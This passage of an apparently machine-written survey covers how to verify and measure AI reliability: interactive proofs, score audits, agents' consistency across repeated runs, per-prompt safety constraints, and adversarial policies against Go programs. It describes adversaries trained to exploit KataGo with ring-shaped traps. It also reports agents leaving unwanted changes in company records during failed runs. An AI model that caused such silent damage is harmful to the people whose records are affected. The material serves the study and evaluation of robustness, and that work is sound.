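A person can also act as the verifier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to people who sometimes make mistakes when checking. In its example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, and repeatedly picks one at random to check.

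Let $d$ be the chance that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim, and $h$ the chance that the person executes it correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most $1-hd$. The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by $1-hd$ after each pass, and rejects the schedule at the first failure. The organiser accepts only if the score reaches 20. For a false claim, the expected score never rises above 1, so the risk of accepting it is at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers and the organiser can stop at any time.

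More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail. If the model answers every question adequately, a correct claim survives $k$ checks with probability at least $h^k$. The formulas give these results for a 5% limit on false acceptance:

| Check | $d$ | $h$ | Passes needed | Correct claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 schedule requirements | 0.05 | 0.95 | 62 | 4% |
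| One of 20 schedule requirements | 0.05 | 0.99 | 60 | 55% |
| Freivalds' check | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% |
| Freivalds' check | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 95% |

Checking requirements at random is inefficient if a single conflict makes the schedule unacceptable. An organiser with $h=0.95$ who went through all 20 requirements once would also miss a lone conflict only 5% of the time. Human checking works much better where each check has a good chance of exposing any false claim.

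People usually want to follow up on suspicious answers, but the model's output can direct their questions towards harmless details. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix these follow-up questions with random checks. If only half of the checks are random and the others might expose nothing, the number of passes needed in the third row rises from 5 to 12.

The theorem assumes $h$, which has to hold after every possible answer from the model, including answers written to confuse the person. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure $h$. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Until someone measures how reliably people check answers from a model that is trying to deceive them, the 5% remains conditional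 on $h$.

### Proving a model's average score

Proofs can also establish claims about averages. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) consider a developer who claims a certain average score and an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. To tell apart averages that differ by $g$, the auditor needs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations by testing alone, but only about $1/g$ with the developer's help.

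In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws about $1/g^2$ inputs and the developer reports the score on each. The auditor checks that the reported scores have the claimed average, then re-evaluates a random selection of the inputs. For $g=0.01$ and scores of 0 or 1, the auditor draws about 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants. To shift the average by 0.01, the developer must falsify at least 1% of the scores. Re-evaluating 100 inputs would catch this 63% of the time, and re-evaluating 300 would catch it 95% of the time.

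The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 inputs if they come from actual use, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in general. If a program generates the inputs and the auditor can choose its random numbers, about 100 inputs are enough, but the result then applies only to synthetic inputs.

Disagreements about scoring set another limit. If the auditor and the developer completely disagree on a share $\rho$ of inputs and differ by up to $\gamma$ on the rest, their averages can differ by up to $\kappa=\rho+(1-\rho)\gamma$. The protocol for this case works only if $g$ is greater than $2\kappa$. If, for example, two teams of raters give opposite verdicts on 1% of replies and agree on the others, the protocol can't resolve differences of two percentage points or less.

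A proof about an average can be combined with proofs of single answers. Verifiability is itself an average, so a developer could use this protocol to prove to an auditor how often a model convinces a fixed, deterministic verifier. Users would then learn how often to expect a proof, and they could still check each one.

### The need for a checkable specification

All the guarantees for single answers require a definition of a right answer and a way to check whether an answer meets it. Problems such as finding a greatest common divisor have both. A hospital could demand a proof that a model calculated a dose correctly from a given formula, but people may not agree on what makes a treatment best for the patient. An assistant can't prove that a request is harmless unless someone has defined "harmless" precisely enough for the verifier to apply.

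A specification can also be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return its output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier can accept a valid proof for this program even if its soundness error is zero, because soundness concerns only the stated claim. Zhang and colleagues mention the same risk for tools that translate informal mathematics into formal proofs, since the formal theorem may not match the original claim.

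Learned verifiers don't need a written specification, but their error rates have to be estimated from labelled samples, which has the same limits as random testing. Amit and colleagues use a hand-written verifier instead, and currently have to train a separate model for each capability.

Another approach lets human judgement supply the definition. In AI safety via debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the human judgements define what is correct in such results, so the proof can't correct a mistake in one of those judgements.

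## Evidence from trained models: average scores against results on single inputs

Most models in use can't prove that their answers are correct, so developers judge them mainly by test scores. Several research groups have compared such scores with results on single inputs. Some ran agents many times on the same task, some changed the safety limits a model must meet in training, and others trained opponents to beat a particular Go program.

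### Running an agent many times on the same task

Suppose a test has two tasks. One agent solves each task half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50%. If we pick one task at random and run it four times, the first agent succeeds every time with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%, and the second with probability 50%.

In general, let $q_x$ be an agent's success rate on task $x$, and let $\bar q$ be the mean of these rates. If the runs are independent, the chance of $k$ successes in $k$ runs on a random task is the mean of $q_x^k$, which lies between two limits:

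$$\bar q^{\,k}\le\mathbb E_x\big[q_x^k\big]\le\bar q.$$

The chance of repeated success equals its lower limit if the agent has the same success rate on every task, and its upper limit if the agent solves each task either always or never. For two runs, the excess over the lower limit is the variance of the success rate across tasks, because $\mathbb E_x[q_x^2]=\bar q^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}_x(q_x)$. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs are often not independent, in which case even the success rate on a single task doesn't determine the chance of repeated success.

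An early result came from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs in the retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight runs of a task only 25% of the time. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight runs only about 2% of the time. Most of the eight-run successes must therefore have come from tasks that GPT-4o solved nearly every time.

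*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 runs per task. Another language model played the customer. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state. Some tasks also had requirements for the final message. The table sorts the tasks into the three groups that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for computer agents.

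| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 78 | 411 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every run. It also has far more tasks that it never solved. Faulty tasks can't explain most of these failures, since Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved. Between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the higher average has fewer tasks that it solved on every run.

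We can use the standard errors that Li and colleagues report to estimate how much of the variance lies across tasks and how much lies within them. The variance of the success rates across tasks is about 507 times the squared standard error. For Astra, this is 0.209 out of a total variance of 0.243, or about 86%. For Kimi-K3, it is 0.122 out of 0.245, or about half.

Kimi-K3 would be the better choice for a user who could check each result and undo a failed attempt, because it solved 94% of the tasks at least once. But failures in these tasks are hard to notice. Among nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed something in the records. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left an unwanted change, which a second attempt wouldn't necessarily remove.

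It is less clear whether agents are becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

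They did not test Astra or Claude Opus 5. If we apply their consistency measure, the mean of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, to the office tasks, GPT-5.2 scores about 0.53, GPT-5.4 about 0.63, GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.62 and Astra about 0.86. Astra's score is much higher than the others, though this is only one benchmark and the settings differed. Astra did not have the highest average, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded on more single runs.

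A model's consistency is itself an average over tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". On each "stop" task, Astra was right on either all three attempts or none. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. Eleven of the 13 agents got no "divert" task right on all three attempts. The agents' failures on these tasks were clearly not bad luck on a single run, though small differences between agents mean little because there were only 18 "divert" tasks.

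In the office test, the simulated customer could word its messages differently in each run, which adds to the variation within a task. The customer was always cooperative, and technical errors counted as failures. Even 20 successes in a row don't establish that a task is safe to delegate, since an agent that fails nearly 14% of the time on that task would still do this 5% of the time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

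METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to a given level. Task length is the time skilled people need to complete the task. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was the longest METR had published at the time, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better at 80%, with 32 minutes.

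METR fits a logistic curve to the results, and the two horizons determine its slope. The odds of success fall from 4 (80% success) to 1 (50% success) as tasks become 10.7 times as long, which is about 3.4 doublings. Each doubling of the length therefore multiplies the odds by about two thirds. Extending the same curve to 99% success would shrink the horizon to about 7 seconds. That is much too far to extrapolate, but it illustrates how little we can infer about near-certain success from a 50% horizon of several hours.

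The curve is flat because length explains only part of what makes a task hard. At a given length, a model may reliably solve some tasks and always fail others, or its success on each task may vary from run to run. *Beyond pass@1* objects that METR's study doesn't analyse the variance across repeated runs, so the horizon can't distinguish these cases. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, succeeds 80% of the time on 27-minute tasks. If it has an 80% chance of success on every such task, the chance that it succeeds in all four of four runs on a task is 41%. If it always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, the chance for a randomly chosen task is 80%.

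The horizons are also uncertain. METR didn't believe the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, because the test had too few long tasks. After METR revised the set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

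### Safety limits on the average and on each prompt

Developers can set safety requirements during training for single inputs or for the average over inputs. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score its harm, or cost. The method requires only that the average cost be at most zero, so very safe replies can offset unsafe ones, an effect called safety compensation.

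Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose a share $s$ of the replies is unsafe, with an average cost of $a$, and the remaining replies have an average cost of $-b$. The model meets the limit whenever $sa\le(1-s)b$, which means that

$$s\le\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a=6$ and $b=12$, two thirds of the replies could be unsafe. That share could be even larger if the safe replies became safer, for example by refusing harmless requests more firmly.

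Peng and colleagues instead require $C(x,y)\le0$ for every prompt and every reply the model might give. This is stricter than limiting each prompt's mean cost, which would still allow occasional unsafe replies. Nobody can search all possible replies, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the limit on average cost as a relaxation that many earlier methods adopted to make training feasible.

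To enforce the stricter limit, Peng and colleagues' method, called RePO, trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big],$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Here $R$ is the helpfulness score and $\lambda$ is the weight on unsafe replies. In Safe RLHF, the corresponding weight falls once the average cost is below zero, so a model that meets the average limit is under less and less pressure to fix its remaining unsafe replies. In RePO, the weight never falls. It keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any reply in the training batches is unsafe.

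Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that uses an average limit. They started from two small language models and generated one reply to each test prompt. The last column gives the change in mean helpfulness score from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Unsafe replies | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | – |
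| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | +0.16 |

After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B met the average limit by a wide margin, yet nearly a quarter of its replies were unsafe. RePO reduced this share by almost two thirds and left both models at least as helpful as they were at the start. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO was 2.74 points less helpful than SACPO, but SACPO did not meet even the average limit.

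The RePO models also met the average limit and were more helpful than the Safe RLHF models, so they were better solutions to the problem Safe RLHF is meant to solve, unless they had moved much further from the original models. The experiments therefore don't show how much a limit on every reply would reduce helpfulness if both kinds of training found the best policy available to them.

A hard limit on every example may also be impossible to meet. Hounie and colleagues allow each example to exceed its limit by a "slack" amount and penalize that slack in training, an idea long used in classification. If the penalty is proportional to the slack, the best slack for each example is exactly $\max(C,0)$, which gives the same penalty as in RePO. In practice, both methods turn the limit on single inputs into a penalty that training can still trade off against other goals.

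Other successors to Safe RLHF address different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on expected harm and adds a guarantee that, with high probability, the trained model meets it. This protects against an unlucky sample, but very safe replies can still offset unsafe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean.

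The evidence for RePO has several weaknesses. The models were small, and the researchers used the same kind of cost model to train them and to measure the share of unsafe replies in the table. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated only 72% of the RePO replies from Alpaca-7B as safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. These ratings put the two methods in the same order as the cost model did, but differed on how safe the models were. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers also compared their model with versions released by the developers of the other methods, so the training may have differed in other ways. Testing one reply per prompt would also miss harmful replies that appear only after thousands of samples.

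### Win rate and exploitability

In a game between two players, the opponent's policy is part of the input. We can score a program by its win rate, which is an average over the opponents it happens to meet, or by its result against the opponent that does best against it. Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\sigma$, with a draw counted as half a win. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of $\pi$ is

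$$E(\pi)=v-\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $v$ is the win rate that a player can secure against every opponent by playing an equilibrium policy. If both players have the same role, or draw lots for it, $v$ is 1/2.

Suppose a program for rock, paper, scissors always plays rock, and 60% of its opponents play scissors, 30% play rock and 10% play paper. Counting a draw as half a win, its win rate is $0.6+0.5\times0.3=0.75$. A program that picks each move with equal probability has a win rate of 0.5, but no opponent can do better than 0.5 against it, so its exploitability is zero. The program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 0.5, the highest possible, because anyone who plays paper beats it every time.

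Nobody can compute the minimum over all opponents in a game as large as Go. Researchers instead train an adversary against a fixed copy of the program. Any adversary they find gives a lower bound on exploitability, but if they find none, the program may still have a weakness.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained adversaries with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. If the players draw lots for who moves first, KataGo's exploitability at that level is therefore at least 0.47.

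The adversaries were bad at Go and lost to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which it failed to defend until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. These programs were strong on average, but in training they had mostly played against themselves and had hardly ever faced an opponent who tried to create such a ring.

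### Attempts to harden Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend a Go program that plays far better than people against a trick that beginners can learn to counter. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the original attack to its training. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary never beat the hardened program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, it won 92% of games.

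The second defence alternated between training an adversary against the current program and training the program against the latest adversary. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the adversary. Given enough search, it learned to beat each adversary and usually all earlier ones, but the next adversary normally found another version of the ring.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The original type mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so it might have learned to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary could still beat it with a ring. Self-play training therefore remains a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

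The next table gives the adversaries' results. The amount of search is the number of "visits" the Go program makes to possible continuations before each move. More search makes the program stronger.

| Go program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
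| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, especially when the program could search more. But a low win rate for one adversary is weak evidence of safety. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, but the ninth-round adversary won 42% even when the same program searched 16 times as much.

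In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents one candidate, MADRID, which, without training an opponent, searches for game situations where an agent does badly. It is not yet known whether such methods would cover enough of the possible rings. The programs seem to learn each variation of the ring separately, whereas people see the variations as nearly the same and handle them the same way.

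Unlike an ordinary opponent, the adversaries could query the program's network as often as they liked and train against a program that didn't change. A developer who watched for repeated losses and updated the program could make an attack harder. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't apply to later versions.

### Chance, variation across inputs and selected inputs

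Repeated runs on the same input give the clearest evidence of how much results vary by chance. Kimi-K3 solved 408 office tasks on some runs but not others, although the simulated customer's wording accounts for part of that variation. The 147 tasks that Astra never solved are evidence of variation across inputs, as are the programs that a verifier misjudged ten times out of ten in the code-checking experiment. METR's gap between 50% and 80% success reflects variation across tasks of different lengths, but the success rate at any one length depends on both task difficulty and chance.

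The comparison of safety limits mainly measures variation across prompts. Because it uses only one reply to each prompt, it can't distinguish prompts that always produce an unsafe reply from those that do so occasionally. The Go results and the faulty-teammate tests with trained attackers both concern inputs that someone selects. KataGo's weakness had almost no effect on its win rate until someone searched for it.
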